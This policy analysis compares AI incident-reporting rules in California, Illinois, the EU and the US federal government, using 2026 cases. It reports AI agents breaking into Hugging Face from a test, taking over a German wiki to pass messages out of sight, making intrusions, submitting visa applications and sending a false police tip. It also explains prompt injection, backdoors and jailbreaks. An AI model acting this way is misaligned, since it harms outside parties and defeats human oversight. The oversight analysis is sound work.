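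Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of what it publishes, then post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. In the Senate's version, the audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, public reports and summaries of internal use, and not the next section, which contains the duty to report incidents. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor would have to check whether the developer followed it, but would not have to look for unreported incidents. Extending the audit to the incident section would be a small change, and it would give someone outside the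 company a reason to look for unreported incidents.

### What Carnegie recommends

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on November 10, studies how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while giving public bodies ways to verify what the companies claim. One member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI, all of which have a stake in how the law is put into practice.

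The report says California should decide early how to triage incident reports, or sort them by urgency, because the first design choices will influence how the state manages AI risk for years. At present, Cal OES is more likely to receive too few reports from developers than too many, since the definition excludes almost everything that happened in 2026, but it may still receive many from the public. One simple way to sort reports is by the answer to the form's question about internal use. Cal OES could also compare each report with the developer's latest summary about internal use, since it receives both, and give priority to incidents that contradict a reassuring summary from the previous month.

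Singer and colleagues also conclude that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One obstacle is SB 53's definition of "critical safety incident". The law instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to this one. The annual reports in New York and Illinois, by contrast, must include any recommended updates to each state's law as a whole.

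The other obstacle is that a developer has to write very little. If it learns more after filing, it "may" amend its report but does not have to, and SB 53 does not expressly empower Cal OES to demand answers to further questions. OpenAI's later technical report substantially changed the public account. If the breach had been reportable, a short statement in July could have satisfied the law, and OpenAI would not have had to send the state anything more in August.

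## What must be reported under EU law?

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told the European Commission about it before telling the public, but experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act required the report. The Act has separate reporting rules for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

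### What counts as a serious incident

Under both sets of rules, companies must report "serious incidents". Article 3 of the Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
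- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is much lower than California's. If a chatbot's bad medical advice leads to one patient's death, the EU definition covers the death, although the company may not have to report it. But the definition has no equivalent of California's rule on deception.

Under the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The effect can be indirect. For example, Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, an article in a Polish daily, describes a person who acts on a system's wrong output and causes serious damage. In the invented case of the misplaced decimal point, a vet who trusted the model's dose would be such a person. But the patients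 are animals, so their deaths would probably count only as harm to property, and only if that harm was serious.

The draft is less helpful when several systems contribute to one harm. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises it for assuming that a single system fails on a single occasion. The paper cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. When hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, it was clear which company would have to report because all the agents were OpenAI's. It would be much less clear if they had come from five companies.

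### High-risk systems

The Act's high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as safety components of medical devices. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the relevant authority.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider files the formal report with the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. For some systems, the report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

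The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally within 15 days. That period starts when the provider learns of the incident or, in some cases, when the deployer does. A provider could therefore have less time to report if the deployer learns of the incident first, which gives it a reason to require deployers to tell it about incidents quickly.

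If time is short, the provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, for example by retraining a faulty model. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and must also inform the Commission.

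Most of these reporting rules have little practical effect yet because the Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

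Article 73 is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, and the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, gives its starting date as August 2, 2026. But the reporting duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems. Until the rules that define those systems take effect, a company could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report.

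The guidance is also late. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on September 26, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page.

### General-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The most powerful ones carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the law presumes a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

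Article 55 requires a provider of such a model to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted from *Article 55*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision). The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days. It also puts no duty on deployers, so the invented airline whose chatbot paid everyone a refund would not have to tell the model's developer under this article, even if the fault was in the model.

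The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Tech Policy Press. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2, 2026, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

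### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details that Article 55 leaves out, and providers may rely on it to demonstrate that they comply. Its safety and security chapter contains a commitment on incident reporting, with different deadlines for different harms. Most of them match Article 73:

| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
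| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

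A company that has signed the Code counts these deadlines from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

The initial report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence that the model was involved. The company must also describe its response and recommend any action the authorities should take. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. By then the company should have analysed the root cause and looked for related patterns in its monitoring, including near misses.

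This is much more demanding than California's "short and plain statement". If OpenAI had filed an initial report under the Code on July 21 and the incident had remained unresolved, an update would have been due by August 18, eight days before the company published its technical report.

The Code requires a company to report near misses only as background to a serious incident. A company that had a hundred near misses but no serious incident would not have to file a report.

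Signatories must keep the information they gather under this commitment for at least five years. But they do not have to store every conversation in case an incident comes to light later, so the rule would not have preserved the early logs in the decimal-point case.

The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission's position does not prevent a victim from suing.

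More than twenty companies have signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to reporting. Meta declined to sign, but it must still obey Article 55 and show in another way that it complies.

The AI Office can also learn of incidents from people other than the provider. Help Net Security describes an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with providers of general-purpose models, including contractors, whom SB 53's whistleblower rules leave out. Users can answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission that its provider has broken Article 55. The public has a separate complaints tool, but it does not accept complaints about that article, so a member of the public who suspected a developer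 of hiding an incident with a general-purpose model would need another way to alert the office.

### Does the Act apply before release?

The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, according to Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. This exclusion covers testing a future product, according to Recital 25, one of the Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another exclusion covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, but this exclusion would be hard to claim for a model meant to become a commercial product.

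Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, points out that it is unclear whether a closed test that goes wrong counts as such testing. OpenAI's agents affected real systems, but OpenAI had intended to keep the agents in an isolated environment, so calling this a real-world test would stretch the usual meaning of the phrase.

Article 55 might not cover an unreleased model even if the testing exclusion did not apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A regulator that wants a report about an unreleased model therefore has to show both that the testing exclusion does not apply and that the model meets the definition.

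Other parts of the law suggest that its duties begin earlier. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run, and later work by the same provider on the result of that run does not create a new model. A version that a developer already sells and another that it is still testing may therefore legally be the same model.

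The guidelines do not clearly cover models that never reach the market. One could read them as making a provider responsible for a model's earlier development only once it releases the model, in which case a developer would have no duty for a model it never releases.

Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this happens if a provider builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Use in purely internal processes is exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer could not use it for its most powerful models.

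On this reading, the law treats internal use differently from testing. In the invented case of the lost archive, staff in an EU office asked an unreleased model to tidy their files. That would have put the model into service, and the Act could apply. In the case of the stray test, the agent altered a real warehouse company's stock records, but the developer was only testing it, so the exclusion might protect the developer. Oddly, the Act would be easier to apply to the failure that harmed only the developer than to the one that harmed an outsider.

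The Code does not resolve this. Companies that sign it promise to manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle, but its reporting commitment has no separate trigger or deadline for internal use.

The Commission has not ruled out a broader interpretation of the Act. It told MLex that internal use, "such as the testing done by OpenAI and Anthropic", might count as market placement, and that it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, responded that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to clarify the exemption as soon as possible, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers a model that escapes from a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for such a model.

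Lagodinsky's complaint is justified. A developer has days to decide whether to report and cannot wait for the Commission to assess its case. A cautious company will report anyway, but a company that would rather not report can cite the plain wording of Article 2.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Küsters, a digitalisation expert at the think tank Centre for European Policy, disagrees in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that the incident probably falls outside the Act because the model was unreleased, the test was internal, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

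The two conclusions are easier to compare once one separates the models involved. OpenAI has attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model, but its first notice also named a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that Sol is a released product, available in Europe. From there, one can build a case for a duty to report in four steps:

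1. Sol was on the EU market at the time of the attack, so the exclusion for testing before release no longer covered it.
2. Sol is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so OpenAI had to report serious incidents under Article 55.
3. Sol contributed to the breach, and the Act covers harm to which a system leads indirectly.
4. The breach was serious enough. Nobody was hurt, but the Code has a deadline specifically for cyberattacks.

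OpenAI could dispute several of these steps. It tested Sol with reduced safeguards and might argue that this version was never on the market, although the Commission's guidelines suggest that both versions are one model. It could also argue that the research model would have broken in without help. If so, Sol would not have caused the harm under the test in the Commission's draft guidance, which is written for high-risk systems.

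The fourth step may be the weakest. If an incident causes no injury, disruption of infrastructure or violation of rights, it counts under the Act only if it seriously harms property, and the Act does not mention cyberattacks. The Code's five-day deadline shows that its drafters expected reports of serious breaches, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition. The case for a duty to report seems somewhat stronger than the case against, mainly because a released model was involved.

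The table shows how much depends on that by changing one fact in each row. The other facts stay the same, except that Sol is absent wherever the research model acts alone.

| Changed fact | Report due? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The research model acts alone | Doubtful | It was in testing and not on the market |
| It acts alone, but shares a pretraining run with a released model | Probably | The guidelines treat both as one model |
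| It acts alone, but staff in the EU also use it to run ChatGPT | Probably | Internal use that is essential to a service for others counts as market placement |
| It acts alone, in a test that OpenAI deliberately runs on live websites | Unclear | Real-world testing is not exempt, but the model may still not be on the market |
| It acts alone and permanently disables a power grid | Doubtful | Greater harm does not put a model on the market |
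| Sol takes part, but the agents never get into Hugging Face | No | A near miss is not a serious incident |

The power grid case is the most troubling. Disabling a grid would clearly be a serious incident, with a two-day reporting deadline under the Code, but the developer could still argue that the Act did not apply to its test. The first three rows are also hard to defend as policy. The same attack would do the same damage to Hugging Face in all of them, but whether the developer had to report it would depend on what the model was derived from or what else the staff used it for.

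Küsters proposes that the Commission use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report incidents in pre-release testing. Guidance would be quickest, but it could only interpret the exclusion in Article 2. If that exclusion covers escaped models, legislators would have to change it.

### What OpenAI told the Commission

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to Commission officials interviewed by Reuters. *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, a Financial Express article that relays the interview, describes the briefings as voluntary, but it is unclear from the officials' quoted remarks whether the companies were required to report. The officials said both companies would send more information, and the Commission would then decide whether to follow up more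 formally.

If the Code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI met it, at least with a first notice. It published its account a day after concluding that its agents were probably responsible, so it must have told the Commission by then. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has published the notice, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained what the Code requires. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, the EU rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn from incidents with the rest of the industry.

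As of September 7, the Commission was still assessing the incidents with help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and had not announced whether it considered the breach reportable. It had also sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, a step MLex calls its first regulatory move under the Act. The requests could reveal similar failures at companies that had not disclosed any.

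OpenAI also filed an incident report about another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission acknowledged receiving the report but would not say when.

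Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the takeover of the wiki, so OpenAI may have reported something the Act does not define as a serious incident. This is encouraging because it suggests that a company will sometimes file a report when its duty is uncertain. But the takeover happened in the spring, and Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission learned of it before the public did.

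## What has the US federal government asked developers to report?

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. In September 2026 the news outlet CNA reviewed American disclosure rules and found that developers have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A month later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation, and a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Officials describe immediate disclosure as an obligation, but no general federal law requires it.

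### Disclosure rules that already existed

Several older rules can apply to an AI failure, depending on the damage it causes. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in the summer of 2026, so the rule did not apply to them. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and federal laws add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance.

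The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will create a broader federal duty. It will require organisations in sectors such as energy, water and communications to report significant cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. Mondaq's *PERSPECTIVE* says the 72 hours begin when the organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and that the duty could cover roughly 316,000 organisations. It cannot take effect until CISA issues the final rule, which the agency was aiming to do in September 2026. Defence contractors cleared for classified work already have to report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

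These rules were written for victims of attacks, so they fit the failures of 2026 badly. CIRCIA requires the organisation that experiences an incident to report it. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the victim might have to report the break-in, while the developer might have to report only the intrusion into its own research systems. Anthropic's visa applications did not involve a break-in.

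The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. This gives developers a reason not to mislead the public, but it sets no deadline for reporting a failed test.

### The guidance of October 16

On October 16, 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) because, ExecutiveGov reports, a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term.

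The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's description of the intended readers, which specifically mentions organisations working with unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face. The practices may also apply to deployers, which should include a developer whose staff use an unreleased agent for their own work, although the practices' title mentions only training and evaluation.

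The central term is "SI control incident". In the definition that National Law Review reproduces, an event must meet four conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agents to take them.
- The actions compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator had imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

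The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it suits development failures much better than California's does. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but could foreseeably have led to one, or was about to.

The word "implicit" would matter in a case like Anthropic's three July intrusions, because the instructions for those tests had set no limits on where Claude could look, but the operator plainly did not intend it to attack real companies. The agencies also list exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example of a control incident, which fits a test machine that someone has mistakenly left online. Anthropic's early explanation that the failure was mainly operational would therefore not have excluded the intrusions from the definition. The word "significant" is easier to dispute. A developer could claim that the false tip to the Philadelphia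 police was too minor to count because it went straight to spam.

In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. An event can be both, but an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment, contacting an outsider or moving machinery.

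### Why prompt injection is excluded

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email. The guidance treats the resulting actions as instructed, because an adversary directed them. It does the same for the actions of a model with a backdoor, which someone has deliberately altered to misbehave in certain circumstances. Neither a prompt injection nor a backdoor counts as the primary cause of a control incident.

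The exclusion separates two problems that need different remedies. After a prompt injection, investigators need to find the attacker and make the model harder to manipulate. If nobody manipulated the model, they need to find out why it exceeded its task. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these very different events can produce similar headlines.

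| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A model under test submits real visa applications | Probably | Probably not, because it broke into nothing |
| An unreleased model deletes its developer's archive (invented) | Probably, if the deletion went beyond the task | Doubtful, because staff had granted the permissions |
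| An attacker's email makes an office assistant leak data | No, because the attacker directed it | Yes |
| GPT-4o flatters its users | No | No |

The distinction can be hard to apply without the logs, which outsiders did not have in the case of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The developer will usually have to be the first to classify the incident, and it may prefer to blame an attacker. But doing so would help it little if it then had to report the attack under a cybersecurity rule.

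The definition is also harder to apply to groups of agents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after exchanging messages, and some of them were arguably following instructions from the others. Because the definition refers to "one or more" agents, it seems more sensible to treat the group as a single source and ask whether anyone outside it ordered the attack.

### Affected parties, government and public

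The last three of the ten practices deal with reporting.

Under Practice 8, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if those systems were not the final target. In a case like Claude Mythos 5's harmful software package, the developer should notify the owners of all 15 systems that ran the package and the security company that the model reached. The developer should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams, and lessons with other companies involved, such as evaluation contractors and infrastructure providers.

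Under Practice 9, which covers reporting to the government, the developer should first meet its legal duties, including any reports it owes to CISA or law enforcement. It should then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which assesses the safety of AI models, and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

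Under Practice 10, developers should share details with the public where appropriate and "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA. That phrase leaves the timing largely to the developer.

Accurate reports depend on some of the earlier practices. The agencies advise developers to preserve the model weights, intermediate versions, logs and records of blocked actions that an investigation needs. They also advise that humans verify the key facts and that models from outside the family that caused the incident cross-check them. Anthropic used Claude to review flagged transcripts of Claude's behaviour, so a second review by another company's model would have brought Anthropic closer to this advice.

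The practices are voluntary, but a National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. The article's lead author contributes to NIST's AI Consortium, one of whose task groups commented on the guidance, and may be inclined to think the guidance important. The prediction is still plausible, because a court or insurer looking for a standard would find few alternatives.

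### What the guidance offers victims

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga made the main criticism of the guidance, in TechRadar. The critic objects that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of the organisations the agents affected was doing either at the time. The critic also objects that the guidance recommends monitoring models, their software, machines and networks, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in persuading businesses that they need more protection than developers give them.

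The critic's argument about timing is persuasive on its own merits. Many companies delete security logs after about 90 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A victim that learns of an intrusion after four months may no longer have the records to find out what the agent did or whether it left a way back in. The critic therefore advises businesses to keep logs longer, write notification terms into contracts with AI vendors, and make sure developers know whom to contact.

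Practice 8 of the guidance is entirely about victims, so the charge that the guidance ignores them goes too far. Its weakness is that victims cannot insist on being notified, because developers are not obliged to notify them. Contract terms would not have helped Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police either, because neither was a customer in the test that affected it.

### NIST's plan for separate guidance

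The October document is part of a larger project. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation at a NIST workshop on May 14, Raunak and Cihon (2026) traced the project to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident response procedures. The best known of these is NIST's Special Publication 800-61. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) told the workshop that it covers cybersecurity incidents, which can include those where an AI system is the victim or target.

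NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises the workshop and sets out what the agency plans to do next. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, describes three pieces of guidance:

| Planned guidance | What it would cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part A of the updated 800-61 | Cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems | The Copilot flaw |
| Possible Part B | Misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm | GPT-4o's flattery |
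| Separate document | Agents that exceed their task during training and evaluation | The attack on Hugging Face |

The October guidance matches the description of the separate document, so NIST has dealt with development failures first. The part that would cover most ordinary failures of released products is only a possibility, and the plan sets no deadlines.

One reason for the division is that a technically secure system can still cause harm through a wrong answer or an unsafe decision. A security team trained to look for intruders may not notice a chatbot's bad medical advice. But one incident can fall into both categories. The attack on Hugging Face was a development failure for OpenAI and an ordinary intrusion for Hugging Face, whose responders would have looked for help in Part A. NIST will need to cross-reference the documents, or a victim's team may miss the advice on dealing with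 a developer.

Workshop participants raised problems that apply to all three documents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that an incident can be hard to reproduce because a model may behave differently under similar conditions. Participants wanted common formats for reports and stronger contract terms on notifying customers. They also thought that keeping prompts and outputs as evidence conflicts with protecting the private information in them.

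### The White House's demand

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

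On October 9, after Anthropic's disclosures about government websites, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Curi and colleagues called this a "mandate" in their headline. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders also warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

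This demand has little legal backing. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15, Stan reports, citing Bloomberg. The demand followed an accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September, which Trump called "morally binding". But the accord does not commit the companies to report incidents to the government. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the accord's four commitments: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the findings.

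Officials have suggested enforcing existing law instead. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Kupor pointed to product liability law and said the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for themselves, as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports. These powers might reach a developer that lies about an incident or recklessly causes damage, but they are much less useful against one that doesn't report a near miss. A company may still comply to avoid angering the White House, but it cannot look up what counts as an incident or how quickly it must report one to satisfy "immediately".

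Michael, who leads the committee on reporting and response, is supposed to supply some of these details. The White House asked him to work out ways for developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The task force's 120-day term ends in mid-February 2027.

Michael's system could cover a wider range of events than the October guidance. In a jailbreak, a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, often after its release. Because the user directed the model's actions, a jailbreak would normally fall outside the definition of a control incident. His committee would still want to know about it. Developers could have to report some failures to the Pentagon, others to NIST and the NSA, and some to all three. A shared form and a single point of contact would avoid much duplication.

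On December 3 the task force met with the accord's signatories and agreed on dates for some of their commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Better controls could help companies discover incidents, but the milestones the White House announced did not include a date for reporting them.

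### Can the receiving agency act independently?

Voluntary reports are more useful if the agency receiving them has the staff to analyse them and the freedom to publish what it learns. Both are in doubt at CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 8, 2026) cites two anonymous former officials who claim that the White House had recently asked CAISSI to report to it informally. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the industry.

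Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its safety assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The article relies on unnamed sources for its claim of political pressure and does not show that anyone has changed a finding. The lack of publications is a more immediate problem for incident reporting. If the centre does not share the reports it receives, other developers cannot use them to avoid the same failures. Sending a copy to the NSA does not solve this, because intelligence agencies rarely publish quickly.

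### The bills before Congress

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would replace voluntary reports with a legal duty. Developers would have to report certain events, including the discovery of dangerous capabilities, to the Department of Commerce within seven days. CNA's September survey describes what appears to be the same bill and lists a model's attempts to evade human oversight among the events developers would have to report. The bill had been introduced but not passed.

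| Measure | Legal status | What to report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities rules | Binding on public companies | Material cybersecurity incidents | Four business days |
| CIRCIA | Passed, but needs a final rule | Significant cyber incidents at critical infrastructure | 72 hours |
| October 16 guidance | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | "As early as feasible" for the public |
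| Task force's demand | Officials call it mandatory, but no general law requires it | Incidents involving a developer's models | "Immediately" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Events that include dangerous capabilities | Seven days |

The rule on dangerous capabilities would be the bill's most unusual feature, because it would cover what a model can do rather than something that has happened. A developer might run a planned test, keep the model safely isolated, and learn that it could carry out a serious cyberattack. The October guidance would not treat this as a control incident, because nothing has gone wrong, but the bill would require the developer to tell the government.

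It is hard to decide when a capability becomes dangerous, because models improve gradually. A vague threshold could lead developers to report every good test result, or give reluctant ones an excuse to report nothing. Congress or the Commerce Department could tie the duty to report to specific tests and scores, but would have to update them often as models improve.

Seven days seems achievable for a first report. Anthropic published its account of the July intrusions six days after finding all three. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, which would have missed the deadline if the tip had qualified and the seven days had started at discovery.

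According to The Vanguard USA, a narrower Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. That rule would not require them to report an agent that exceeded its task without breaching anyone's security.

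## What should a report contain, and how does that change with its reader?

The bills before Congress deal mostly with which events a developer must report and how quickly. They leave open what the report should contain, which depends on who will read it. NIST, NSA and CISA's October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), has separate practices for affected parties, government and the public. Customers and other developers also need different facts for the decisions they make after a failure.

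| Reader | Decision | Facts needed | When | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, warn others or demand changes | Dates, model version, known harm, whether the danger continues | Within days, then updates | Very little, if the regulator can keep it confidential |
| Affected party | How to contain and repair the damage | Systems and times involved, what changed, whom to call | On the day of a credible suspicion | Other victims' details |
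| Other developers | Whether to stop a similar test or search old records | Conditions of the failure, signs to look for | Within days | The victim's name, private data, business secrets |
| Customers | Whether to keep using the product and recheck past work | Versions and dates affected, symptoms, workarounds | Once the company confirms a fault | Other customers' data |
| Public | Whether to trust the company, and whether the rules need to change | Timeline, harm, cause, changes made | A short notice early, a postmortem within weeks | Names of victims who object, methods an attacker could copy |

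### What each reader does with the report

A regulator first has to decide which reports are urgent. It can do that without knowing the cause, so the first notice can leave that open. Sidhu and colleagues found that reporting frameworks differ on when to collect details about the cause. The European Commission's template initially covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to the final report. The OECD and CSET frameworks include detailed categories of cause from the outset. The Commission's approach suits development failures better, because Anthropic's first diagnosis of its July intrusions did not hold up after six weeks of analysis. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance can produce uninformative answers, so a first notice should at least list possible factors for the company to tick.

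Later reports should show whether the developer has fixed the failure. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure and having someone check whether they did. A final report should therefore record each change, with its date, and whether the company has resumed the activity that went wrong. The October guidance, as The Vanguard USA describes it, advises operators to check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent. A regulator could ask for the results of those checks.

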